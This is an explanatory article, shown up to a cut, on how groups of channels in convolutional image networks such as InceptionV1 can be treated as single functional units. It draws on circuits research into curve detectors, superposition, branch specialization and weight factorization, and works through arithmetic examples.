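# Deep circuits in convolutional networks: treating a group of channels as one functional unit

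## Channels, filters, features and circuits

A convolutional neural network, a standard kind of model for recognising images, passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns one stack of number grids into another, and each grid is called a channel. The first stack is the image itself, with one channel each for red, green and blue. Deeper stacks can hold hundreds of channels. Training sets the weights that produce them, so nobody decides beforehand what any one channel is for. Some turn out to respond to edges at a particular angle, others to dog heads, and often several seem to share a function. Researchers studying these networks therefore have to decide when several channels count as one functional unit. The term "deep circuit" has no settled definition, but here it means a group of channels that spans two or more layers and computes one thing together.

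### One output value by hand

The arithmetic of a single layer already ties channels to one another. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, define a convolutional layer with several channels by a sum that one can arrange channel by channel:

$$H_{i,j,d} = \sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{a,\,b} X_{i+a,\,j+b,\,c}\; V_{a,b,c,d}\Big)$$

Here X is the incoming stack and H is the outgoing one. The indices i and j give a position in the grid, c indexes the input channels, and d indexes the output channels. The offsets a and b range over a small window around the position, and V holds the weights. The weights that share one value of d form a filter, which produces one output channel from all the input channels together. The weights that share both c and d form a kernel, the small grid that links one input channel to one output channel. Many textbooks use "filter" and "kernel" interchangeably.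 A layer usually also adds a constant, the bias, to each output channel and then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

Take two input channels, A and B, each a 3×3 grid, with a 2×2 kernel for each:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\\7&8&9\end{pmatrix},\quad K_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\3&4&5\\6&7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad K_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

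With the window in the top left corner, channel A contributes 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37. Channel B contributes 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The output value is the sum, 56. Sliding the window over the three remaining positions gives 72, 104 and 120.

Only the sum, 56, goes on to the next layer. The split into 37 from channel A and 19 from channel B is lost, and many other pairs of inputs would have given the same total. A bias makes the output depend more strongly on the two inputs together. Suppose the bias is −40, so that the ReLU outputs 56 − 40 = 16. Without channel A's contribution, the sum would be 19 − 40 = −21, and without channel B's, it would be 37 − 40 = −3. The ReLU would turn either result into zero. The output channel is active only because both inputs are, so neither can be credited with a separate share of the 16.

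Zhang and colleagues conclude from this arrangement that training optimises a layer's channels to be useful jointly, so a network that detects edges need not have a single channel that detects them. A weighted mixture of channels, called a direction in channel space, may detect them instead.

### Features and circuits

Directions are also the basis of the vocabulary that most work on the subject uses, which comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They define a feature as a scalar function of the input, that is, a rule that assigns a single number to an image or a patch of it. The features they study are directions in a layer, and often simply individual channels. If u is a list of weights with one entry per channel, the feature has the value

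$$f_{i,j} = \sum_c u_c\, X_{i,j,c}$$

at each position. When only one entry of u differs from zero, the feature is a channel. When several do, no single channel holds it. Olah and colleagues reserve the phrase "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

A circuit, in the same essay, is a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are features and its edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. Between two channels the edge is just the kernel that links them. Between a direction u in one layer and a direction v in the next, the edge is a weighted sum of kernels:

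$$K_{a,b} = \sum_c \sum_d u_c\, V_{a,b,c,d}\, v_d$$

The definition therefore already allows groups, since a fixed mixture of channels can serve as one node. But it gives no rule for choosing the mixture and no test for whether a subgraph includes everything that matters. Olah and colleagues often worked with fewer than a dozen features at a time but acknowledged that circuits could be much larger.

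*Zoom In* (2020) makes three deliberately speculative claims: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights join them into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. It describes the evidence for the third claim as only anecdotal and acknowledges that many researchers doubt the first. If features are directions, it is unclear why the directions that coincide with single channels should be special. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which covers how to picture what a network responds to, reviews two studies that disagree on this. One found random directions just as meaningful as single channels, while the other found single channels interpretable more often. The article itself found that random directions were often interpretable, but less often than single channels. It is therefore sensible to start with single channels,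 but not to insist on studying only those.

### InceptionV1

Nearly all the early work on circuits examined one network, now mostly called InceptionV1. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights and won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It is old and small by current standards, which is part of its appeal to people who want to inspect every channel.

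The network starts with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine larger blocks named mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b. Writers treat each block as one layer and shorten its name to 3a, 3b and so on, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) does. A number after the layer name identifies the channel, so mixed3a 136, or 3a:136, is channel 136 of mixed3a. Mixed3a has 256 channels, each a 28×28 grid of values. Mixed3b has 480 channels of the same size, and mixed4e has 832 channels of 14×14. Much of the literature uses "neuron" or "unit" to mean a whole channel, because one filter does the same computation at every position.

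Inside each block the input goes through four parallel branches, and the block stacks their outputs. In mixed3b, a branch of 1×1 convolutions supplies 128 channels, a 3×3 branch 192, a 5×5 branch 96, and a branch that starts with pooling (taking the largest value in each neighbourhood) 64. To save computation, the 5×5 branch first combines the 256 channels of mixed3a into 32 mixtures, from which it computes all 96 of its output channels. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of these two steps together to get one 5×5 kernel for each pair of input and output channels, and note that this ignores a ReLU between the steps.

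The idea of grouping channels also influenced the network's design. Szegedy and colleagues started from a theoretical result by Arora and colleagues, under which one can build a good network layer by layer by clustering units whose outputs correlate strongly. The branched block is a fixed, hardware-friendly approximation to such clusters. Its designers warned that the network's success did not show that this principle was right. Training still determines which features form in each branch. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) reported examples of specialised branches in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e.

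The best-known circuit in this network detects curves. Mixed3b contains a family of channels that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. They take input from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The kernel from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later channel thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Kernels from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the whole curve, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response. Olah and colleagues regard this as an algorithm that one can read directly off the weights, though they also mention many smaller connections whose role they do not know.

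### Tools for examining a channel

To interpret a kernel, researchers first need some idea of what the channels it connects respond to. Feature visualisation provides this by generating an image that activates a chosen channel. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the channel's activation. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the image is causal evidence of what the channel responds to. Without constraints, the procedure produces high-frequency noise that activates the channel but shows nothing recognisable, so practitioners restrict it, for instance by shifting, rotating or scaling the image slightly at every step. The procedure also tends to produce a single extreme example. *Feature Visualization* adds a term to the objective that rewards a batch of images for differing from one another, which can reveal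 other things that activate the same channel.

Dataset examples are real images, sorted by how strongly they activate the channel. They show how the channel behaves in ordinary use, but they don't separate what activates it from what merely appears alongside. For example, many of the images that most strongly activate 3b:379, a curve detector, are clocks. Looking only at the top of the ranking can also miss some of what a channel responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a channel in another network that responds most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers, and none of its nine strongest images contains a flower.

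For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues sampled images across the full range of 3b:379's activations, and Cammarata labelled over 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. The channel fires in only 11% of cases. When each image is weighted by its contribution to the channel's average output, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and pictures of what had driven the channel did reveal faint curves in many images labelled as having none. Even so, 55% is modest for one of the most thoroughly studied channels in any network.

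A tuning curve, a tool borrowed from neuroscience, plots a channel's response as one property of the image changes. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated images, each curve detector responded in a bump around its preferred orientation, and as one stopped responding, the next began. Examining a single detector could not have revealed this pattern across the family. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which drove channels as much as 24 standard deviations above their average activation on real images.

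All these methods record what excites a channel. To find out how the rest of the network uses the channel, researchers ablate it: they replace its activation and measure the change downstream. The result depends on the replacement. In the worked example above, before any bias, replacing channel A with zeros (zero ablation) lowers the output from 56 to 19. Replacing it with its mean, which is 5, makes it contribute 5×(1+2+3+4) = 50 and raises the output to 69. Resampled ablation inserts values from another input. If another image has 5, 6, 8 and 9 in that corner, channel A contributes 77 and the output rises to 96. The channel therefore appears to raise the output under zero ablation and to lower it under the other two. Zero is a normal value for a channel such as 3b:379, which is at zero most of the time, but setting an always-active channel to zero may put the network in a state that no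 real image produces.

Activation patching, like ablation, replaces channel activations during a run. The researcher runs the network on two images, say one with a dog and one without, copies the activations of some channels from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output moves towards "dog". This tests whether the channels carry enough information to change the output, whereas ablation tests whether the output depends on them. Both methods can mislead when applied to one channel at a time, because another channel with the same content may compensate for the change.

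Olah and colleagues also tested their explanation of how the curve detectors work by setting all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and its responses closely resembled those of the original detectors. They did not claim that their tests together rule out the detectors occasionally firing for something other than curves.

### Polysemantic channels and superposition

Many channels fail these tests because they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call such channels polysemantic. Channel 4e:55, in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A channel that fires for dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic in this sense, because both are cases of one thing. Feature visualisation is evidence against the idea that 4e:55 detects some subtle shape shared by cats and cars, because the images contain whiskers and eyes,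 furry legs, and shiny car fronts as distinct items. *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, which displays the network's channels layer by layer, notes that some channels from mixed4d onwards react to several unrelated concepts.

Olah and colleagues attribute the mixing of features within channels to superposition, in which a network spreads features over shared channels so that it can hold more features than it has channels. Their evidence is a car detector in mixed4c, which responds to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several channels that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from everything else, so the mixing cannot be due to difficulty in telling cars from dogs.

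Suppose two channels carry three features, with directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), and that channel values can be negative, for simplicity. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product with its direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½, which the ReLU turns into the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, each at strength 1, each reads ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs in the same patch of an image. Larger layers can carry many more features this way, because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

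Polysemantic channels do not prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, lists three other causes of polysemanticity. The simplest is that features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the channels. Suppose two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both channels respond to both features, so each looks polysemantic when inspected separately, but together the two channels represent the two features without interference.

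Newer methods try to find the directions without assuming that they coincide with channels. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a larger list. For mixed3a and mixed3b, the list had eight times as many directions as the layer had channels. At least some channels that researchers had been unable to interpret turned out to help represent interpretable features. The autoencoders also recovered curve features missing from the known curve detectors in mixed3b, whose joint tuning curves had visible gaps between orientations.

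## What could make several channels one unit

### Splitting one channel in two

The number of channels in a layer does not settle how many functional parts the layer has. In the worked example above, channel A contributed 37 and channel B contributed 19 to an output of 56. Suppose someone replaces A with two copies, A₁ and A₂, each with the same incoming filter and bias as A. Both copies then take A's value at every position of every image. If the kernels that lead out of them are half as strong as before, the next layer receives what it always received (the star stands for sliding the kernel over the grid):

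$$K_A * A \;=\; \tfrac12 K_A * A_1 \;+\; \tfrac12 K_A * A_2$$

Each copy contributes 18.5, and the output is still 56. The layer has gained a channel, but no image can reveal the difference.

The kernel can be split with any two multipliers that add up to one, not just two halves. With 3 and −2, the copies contribute 111 and −74, which again makes 37. A₁ now excites whatever A₂ inhibits, so someone comparing their outgoing weights might well put them in opposing groups. Ablating one copy is no more reliable, since setting A₁ to zero lowers the output from 56 to 37.5 in the halved version and to −55 in the other. Setting both copies to zero gives 19 in either version, so the pair's combined effect doesn't depend on how the kernel is split.

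The equivalence holds for the network's outputs but not for further training. Under plain gradient descent, each copy's outgoing weight would receive the same gradient as A's original weight, so the sum of the two would initially change twice as fast as the original weight would have.

Counting channels can also underestimate the number of functional units, because a polysemantic channel such as 4e:55 has several functions. A layer can therefore have more or fewer functional units than channels.

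### The working definition

A channel group is any set of channels that someone proposes as belonging together. A deep circuit consists of a channel group that spans two or more layers and the weights between its channels, which together compute one thing. This definition is stricter than the definition of a circuit in Olah and colleagues' *Zoom In*, which includes any subgraph of features and weights, whether or not it has a single function.

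Interpretability researchers do not appear to use "deep circuit" as a technical term, and the closest expressions mean other things. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) introduces the "convolutional arithmetic circuit", a network architecture that helps prove that deep networks can express functions for which shallow ones would need to be enormous. *NeurFlow* (2025) is closer to the sense used here. For each image class, it builds a tree whose nodes are groups of neurons and whose edges measure how strongly the groups interact. But it describes each group by the set of visual features it encodes, so a node may have several functions. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) aims for one concept per circuit and builds each circuit by repeatedly adding connected neurons from layer to layer. The working definition combines the neuron groups in *NeurFlow* with the single function in *Granular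 Concept Circuits*.

### Four kinds of group

The weak point of the definition is "one thing", which means something different for each kind of group that researchers have proposed.

Near-duplicates are the simplest kind. They have one function if a single channel could replace them, and this can happen in two ways. If two channels always have proportional activations, their outgoing weights may differ freely, because one channel with the combined weights would do the same work. If their outgoing kernels are proportional instead, with the second r times the first, the next layer receives

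$$K * x_1 + rK * x_2 \;=\; K * (x_1 + r\,x_2)$$

Only the sum in brackets matters downstream, even if the two channels respond to quite different images. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows something close to this in the inputs to the high-low frequency detectors. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, these fifteen channels of mixed3a appear to respond to a high-frequency pattern on one side and a low-frequency pattern on the other. Each detector takes its input from a high-frequency "factor" and a low-frequency "factor", and each factor is a combination of channels in the previous layer.

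A family consists of channels that detect one pattern at different orientations. Here "one function" means one rule applied to differently turned copies of the image. If f₀ is the detector for the upright pattern, the member tuned to the angle θₖ computes

$$f_k(x) = f_0(R_{-\theta_k}\,x)$$

where R rotates the image. The curve detectors of mixed3b are the standard example. Unlike duplicates, they respond to different images, and a single channel could not replace them without losing the orientation.

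A direction is a weighted sum of channels, each with its own weight, and it has a meaning that the individual channels may lack. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, describes a feature of the second convolutional layer that responds to brightness gradients. Earlier attempts to classify channel 44, the channel most involved in this feature, had failed. An autoencoder split that channel's activity into brightness gradients of several orientations, colour contrast and edge-like patterns. Channel 44 belongs to all these directions, so the groups overlap, and a method that assigns each channel to exactly one group cannot find them all.

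The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on its settings. Channel 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. As Gorton raised the penalty for using many directions at once, the maximum activation of the third feature fell and those of the two curve detectors rose. The third feature may therefore have been a failure of the autoencoder rather than something the network represents.

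Finally, a chain runs through successive layers, and its single function is whatever its last step computes. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor first combine into detectors, in many orientations, for a border with colour on one side and none on the other. The next step combines these detectors into channels that respond to a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse, whichever way the image is turned. The oriented detectors are an intermediate result, and anyone who studied them alone would miss one of their main uses.

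Only a chain spans several layers, so only a chain can be a deep circuit. Its nodes can consist of duplicates, families or directions. The easiest way to judge whether such a node should count as one unit is to look at two cases where researchers know the channels well but the answer is still open.

### Rotated detectors: one unit or ten?

Olah and colleagues describe the ten curve detectors of mixed3b as approximately equivariant. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input amounts to transforming its output in a corresponding way:

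$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, f(x) is the list of ten activations at one position in the image. On the left, g rotates the image about that position by a tenth of a full turn. On the right, g moves every activation one place along the list, so a curve that used to excite the third detector now excites the fourth. Real families follow this only roughly, and some are missing members.

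The symmetry extends to the weights. If a family is perfectly regular, the kernel between an early detector and a later one depends only on the angle between their preferred orientations, apart from a rotation of the kernel itself. Olah and colleagues show this for four early and four later curve detectors spaced 90° apart. The 16 kernels between them cover only four relative angles, so four kernels and a rule for rotating them describe the whole set. They compare a family to a function copied throughout a computer program, which someone who recognises the copies has to understand only once.

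They also trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the channels had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They did not tune it and described its accuracy as abysmal, but it learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur. In such a network, the whole curve family is one filter used at 16 rotations. This is good evidence that the family has a single template, but it doesn't show whether the later layers of InceptionV1 use its members as one unit.

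How later channels use the curve detectors is evidence against treating them as interchangeable. A circle detector responds to curves that bend around a common centre, while an "evolute" detector responds to curves that face away from the centre. Both take input from the same ten curve detectors, but they differ in which orientation has to appear where. If the ten channels were one unit in the sense that A₁ and A₂ are, the network could not distinguish a circle from an evolute.

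In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. A block switches on or off as a whole, but while it is on, the activation can take any position within it. They applied this method to InceptionV1 and found that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth set of points in activation space along which the curve's properties change gradually.

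A simplified version shows how this could produce the familiar family. Suppose the network represents a curve of orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Let detector k compare that point with the one for its own preferred orientation, subtract a threshold b, and apply a ReLU:

$$r_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos\theta\cos\theta_k + \sin\theta\sin\theta_k - b\big) = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta-\theta_k) - b\big)$$

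Each detector then responds most strongly at its preferred orientation and less on either side, as the real ones do, even though all ten are computed from the same two numbers. Fel and colleagues also report additional Fourier modes, components that vary faster as the curve turns, so the actual structure is richer. In this picture, the curve features that Gorton found between the known detectors look more like further readings from the same manifold than missing members of a family.

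The method assumes that blocks exist, so it cannot by itself prove that the network uses them. It models activations as a sum of points on a few manifolds, which Fel and colleagues call a hypothesis. They tested the method on artificial data in which they had planted manifolds. Its three variants reconstructed between 93% and 97% of the variance of each planted factor, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. So the method finds such structure when it is there, and the curve result deserves some weight.

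On balance, the curve family is best seen as one unit with an internal coordinate, the orientation of a curve at each position. Its ten channels compute this orientation together, but later layers can read each channel separately. Ablating all ten as a group would not reveal this structure, because it can only remove the orientation information, not vary it.

Grouping channels into one unit becomes less certain as the transformation that relates them becomes less exact. Olah and colleagues also count as families detectors that differ in hue or scale, left- and right-facing dog snouts, short- and long-snouted dog heads, and human and dog versions of one feature. No simple operation on an image turns a person into a dog, so a researcher has to judge by eye whether the two features correspond. A catalogue in Distill, the online journal that published much of this work, relies on similar judgements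 to sort all 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into "neuron groups". Its compilers suspected that some groups were real but regarded many others as categories of convenience.

Training also affects how regular a network becomes. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) proposes a measure of learned equivariance that can be compared between layers. It found more equivariance in networks with less capacity and in those trained on artificially varied images. A network can be equivariant without containing rotated copies of a channel, so these results are weak evidence of how many families it contains.

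### Does a shared branch mean a shared function?

The second hard case concerns where channels sit. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that related channels often collect in one of InceptionV1's parallel branches. All nine channels of mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour are in its 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 channels. If features were scattered at random, the probability of this would be

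$$\binom{32}{9}\Big/\binom{256}{9} \approx 2.5\times 10^{-9}$$

In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related channels are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 channels. Voss and colleagues estimate the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰.

Chance therefore can't explain these numbers, but their size doesn't show whether the channels share a function. The "curve-related" category is broad, including circles, spirals and S-shapes, yet it covers less than a third of the branch, so calling the branch a curve unit would misdescribe most of its channels. The other 66 channels include a disproportionate number of boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with curve detectors.

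Filter size may partly explain why certain features gather in one branch, since a 5×5 window may suit curves better than a 3×3 one, but it can't be the only cause. Voss and colleagues point out that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features at the same scale. If only filter size mattered, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should contain curves and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b should contain colour detectors, and neither does.

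Voss and colleagues propose that the main cause is a feedback loop during training, though they offer this as an intuition and did not test it directly. If the mixtures from which a 5×5 branch computes its output happen to be slightly more useful for curves than for colour, training will favour curve detectors in that branch. With those detectors in place, training then tends to make the mixtures even more useful for curves.

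Researchers have tested whether splitting layers into branches creates the grouping of channels or only reveals it. In AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, the designers split the first two layers into two branches so that they could train the network on two graphics processors. One branch developed black-and-white edge detectors, and the other developed detectors for coarse patches of colour. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other architectures, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

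Such regularity suggests a structure that exists even without branches. Voss and colleagues looked for it in the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They ignored the weights' signs and applied a singular value decomposition, which extracts the main patterns in how channels connect. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next appeared to follow frequency, meaning how fine or coarse a texture is. They inferred that a layer with more than two branches might also divide by frequency, and a small network with four branches seemed to do so.

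This part of the evidence comes from the first two layers, where features are simplest. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw at most dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that these were more than noise. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) calls the earlier observations qualitative and tries to explain the role of gradient descent. It reports that branched image-generating networks separate pictures of animals into meaningful components such as fur.

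More recent work by Gorton with sparse autoencoders suggests that many features in mixed3b are spread across several branches. She first trained the autoencoders on single branches, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. When she trained one on the whole layer, the most specialised features had about 80% of their positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and others had almost none there. The features concentrated in that branch were disproportionately curve detectors, as Voss and colleagues would predict, but no feature lay entirely within it.

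In the middle layers, Bozoukov traced a chain that seems to pass from one 5×5 branch to the next. Features in mixed4b for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which in turn feeds features for white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The architecture doesn't force a chain to take this route, because the branches reunite after every block. Bozoukov counts the mixed4c feature as specialised because about 40% of its norm, the length of its direction, comes from the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If a direction were spread evenly over all 512 channels, the branch would hold 12.5% of its squared length, but the part inside the branch would be about 35% as long as the whole. The 40% figure therefore shows strong concentration if it is a share of squared length, but hardly any if it is a ratio of lengths.

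Sharing a branch is evidence that channels share inputs, and the architecture guarantees some of this sharing. All 96 channels in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, for example, are computed from the same 32 mixtures of earlier channels. A branch is a sensible place to look for a group, but showing that any of its channels form one requires other evidence.

### Four criteria

These cases suggest four questions to ask of any channel group. Do its members have similar connections? Do they respond to similar images? Does the group have a joint causal effect on later layers? And is it specific, meaning that it does its supposed job and little else? A group can meet one of these criteria and fail another, so each needs its own evidence.

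Similar wiring means that the members have similar incoming filters or similar outgoing kernels, if necessary after a rotation or reflection. One can check this without showing the network any images. Similar response means that their activations rise and fall together across many images. InceptionV1's detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads meet the wiring criterion but not the response criterion. Their kernels to a later, general dog-head detector are mirror images, but a left-facing head excites only one of them. Channels can also be similar in their incoming filters but not in their outgoing kernels. For example, the two copies of channel A with multiples of 3 and −2 have identical incoming filters, and therefore identical responses, but their outgoing kernels have opposite signs.

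A group of channels has a joint causal effect when intervening on the whole group produces an effect that no single channel accounts for. The channels do not have to be similar. *What One Neuron Knows*, a news summary of research that matched individual channels to visual concepts, describes a network that recognised ski resorts using separate channels for snow, mountains, trees and houses. When researchers set those channels to zero, the network could no longer recognise ski resorts. The channels respond to things that look nothing alike, such as snow and houses, and belong together only because the same later decision depends on all of them.

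One might try to measure how far two channels act jointly by comparing the drop in output when both are removed with the drops from removing each alone:

$$I = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

In the worked example without a bias, removing both channels lowers the output by 56, removing A lowers it by 37 and removing B lowers it by 19, so I is zero and the channels' contributions add up. With a bias of −40 the output is 16, and removing A, B or both reduces it to zero. Then I = 16 − 16 − 16 = −16, because there is no output unless both channels are present. If either channel could fully replace the other, removing one would change nothing and removing both would lower the output by 16, giving I = +16. An interaction of zero doesn't prove that channels are unrelated, because the halved copies of channel A also score zero (37 − 18.5 − 18.5), and no two channels could be more closely related.

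Requiring specificity helps exclude groups that are too large. Setting every channel in a layer to zero would also stop the network from recognising ski resorts, so by joint effect alone the entire layer would count as a ski-resort unit. Even the four kinds of channel in that example may fail this test, since a channel for trees presumably also helps the network recognise forests and parks. But a curve detector can be specific and still have many uses, because it gives circle detectors and evolute detectors the same information about a curve.

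## Grouping channels by their weights

Similar wiring is the easiest of the four criteria to check because it requires no test images, but the number of weights makes this difficult. Mixed3a and mixed3b alone have 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of channels between them. Researchers have therefore looked for a few patterns that account for many kernels at once, either in the inputs to channels they already understand or across a whole network.

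### Fine texture on one side, smooth on the other

The high-low frequency detectors are an example of what the search can find when it starts from known channels. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) first had to establish what these fifteen channels of mixed3a respond to. Many of the images that activate 3a:136 most strongly show a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. But the channel also fires where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, and on the text of a watermark. It therefore detects a change in texture, which often but not always coincides with the edge of an object.

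The researchers then drew artificial patterns with a high frequency (fine texture) on one side and a low frequency (smooth texture) on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered the full circle.

Judging by the weights, each detector in this family probably gets its orientation by placing inputs that don't depend on orientation on different sides, rather than by collecting evidence from smaller borders that already run in its direction. Most of the strong kernels from conv2d2, the layer just before mixed3a, to 3a:110 either excite on the left and inhibit on the right or do the reverse. The kernels to the other detectors divide in the same way along different axes, and they always split the conv2d2 channels into the same two clusters, one that responds to textures of generally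 high frequency and one that responds to textures of generally low frequency.

### Expanding and factoring the weights

These kernels are not stored in the network as such. Between conv2d2 and the detectors, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the channels to a smaller number of mixtures, from which a 3×3 convolution computes the output. Schubert and colleagues therefore multiplied the two sets of weights, as Olah and colleagues did for the 5×5 branch:

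$$E_{a,b,c,d} = \sum_m R_{c,m}\, V_{a,b,m,d}$$

R holds the weights from channel c to mixture m, V holds the weights from the mixture to detector d, and E holds what *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) calls expanded weights. The same idea works across several layers. Researchers usually compute expanded weights as gradients through the network, after removing each non-linear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one.

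Expanded weights can reveal a pattern that is not visible in the direct kernels. Channel 3b:208 detects a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs are several mixed3a channels that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights back to conv2d2 shows that their combined effect is to detect an absence of colour in the centre.

To check whether the two clusters behind the high-low frequency detectors were real, Schubert and colleagues used one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This method approximates the expanded weights by a small number of factors, here two:

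$$E_{a,b,c,d} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{2} C_{c,k}\, S_{k,a,b,d}, \qquad C_{c,k}\ge 0$$

The loading C measures how much channel c belongs to factor k, and S specifies where each detector uses that factor and with what sign. "One-sided" means that only the loadings must be zero or positive. A channel therefore can't belong negatively to a factor, but the spatial weights in S can excite or inhibit.

The five strongest channels in each factor had the following loadings:

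| Input layer | High-frequency factor | Low-frequency factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

Loadings can be compared meaningfully only within a factor, because doubling all of a factor's loadings and halving its spatial weights leaves the product unchanged. The larger high-frequency loadings therefore don't make that factor more important. In conv2d2, the strongest high-frequency channel has 1.7 times the loading of the fifth strongest, while the same ratio for the low-frequency factor is 1.3, so the low-frequency group depends less on any one channel.

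Schubert and colleagues tested whether the factors stand for high and low frequency in general, which the weights alone could not show. They used artificial images that each contained only one frequency, with wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it, and they also rotated the patterns. Rotation had little effect on either factor, and each responded to the frequencies that its name suggests. This is good evidence, because they had found the factors without using any images.

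The names still simplify the factors slightly. The high-frequency factor also responds a little to bright green and magenta, which may explain why feature visualisations of the detectors show those colours on the textured side. Channel 181 of conv2d2, which detects contrasts between textures, is also hard to classify. Its kernel to 3a:70 looks like those of the high-frequency cluster, with perhaps a slight positive bias, possibly because the channel responds more strongly to fine textures. If the high-low frequency detector used channel 181 to detect the border directly, the kernel would be a solid positive stripe down the middle.

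The bottleneck in InceptionV1's architecture may also explain why the two factors came out so clearly, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for expanded weights has the same form as the factorisation, with the mixtures in place of the factors. Detectors that draw on the same mixture automatically receive the same blend of conv2d2 channels.

The researchers therefore looked for similar detectors in other networks. They found them as single channels in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Factoring the weights that feed into the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again produced a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor, and they report that similar factors appear in models without the bottleneck. The evidence for these other networks, feature visualisations and spatial weights, is weaker than the tuning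 curves for InceptionV1, but it makes the bottleneck an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

### How the constraint creates two groups

There is a further reason for caution, which has to do with the factorisation itself. Suppose a detector has only two positions, left and right, and four input channels with the weights (2, −2), (1, −1), (−2, 2) and (−1, 1). With non-negative loadings, two factors fit these weights exactly:

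$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\\-2&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\\0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Channels 1 and 2 form one group, and channels 3 and 4 form another. But if the loadings can be negative, a single factor fits the same weights just as well:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\\-2&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\-2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

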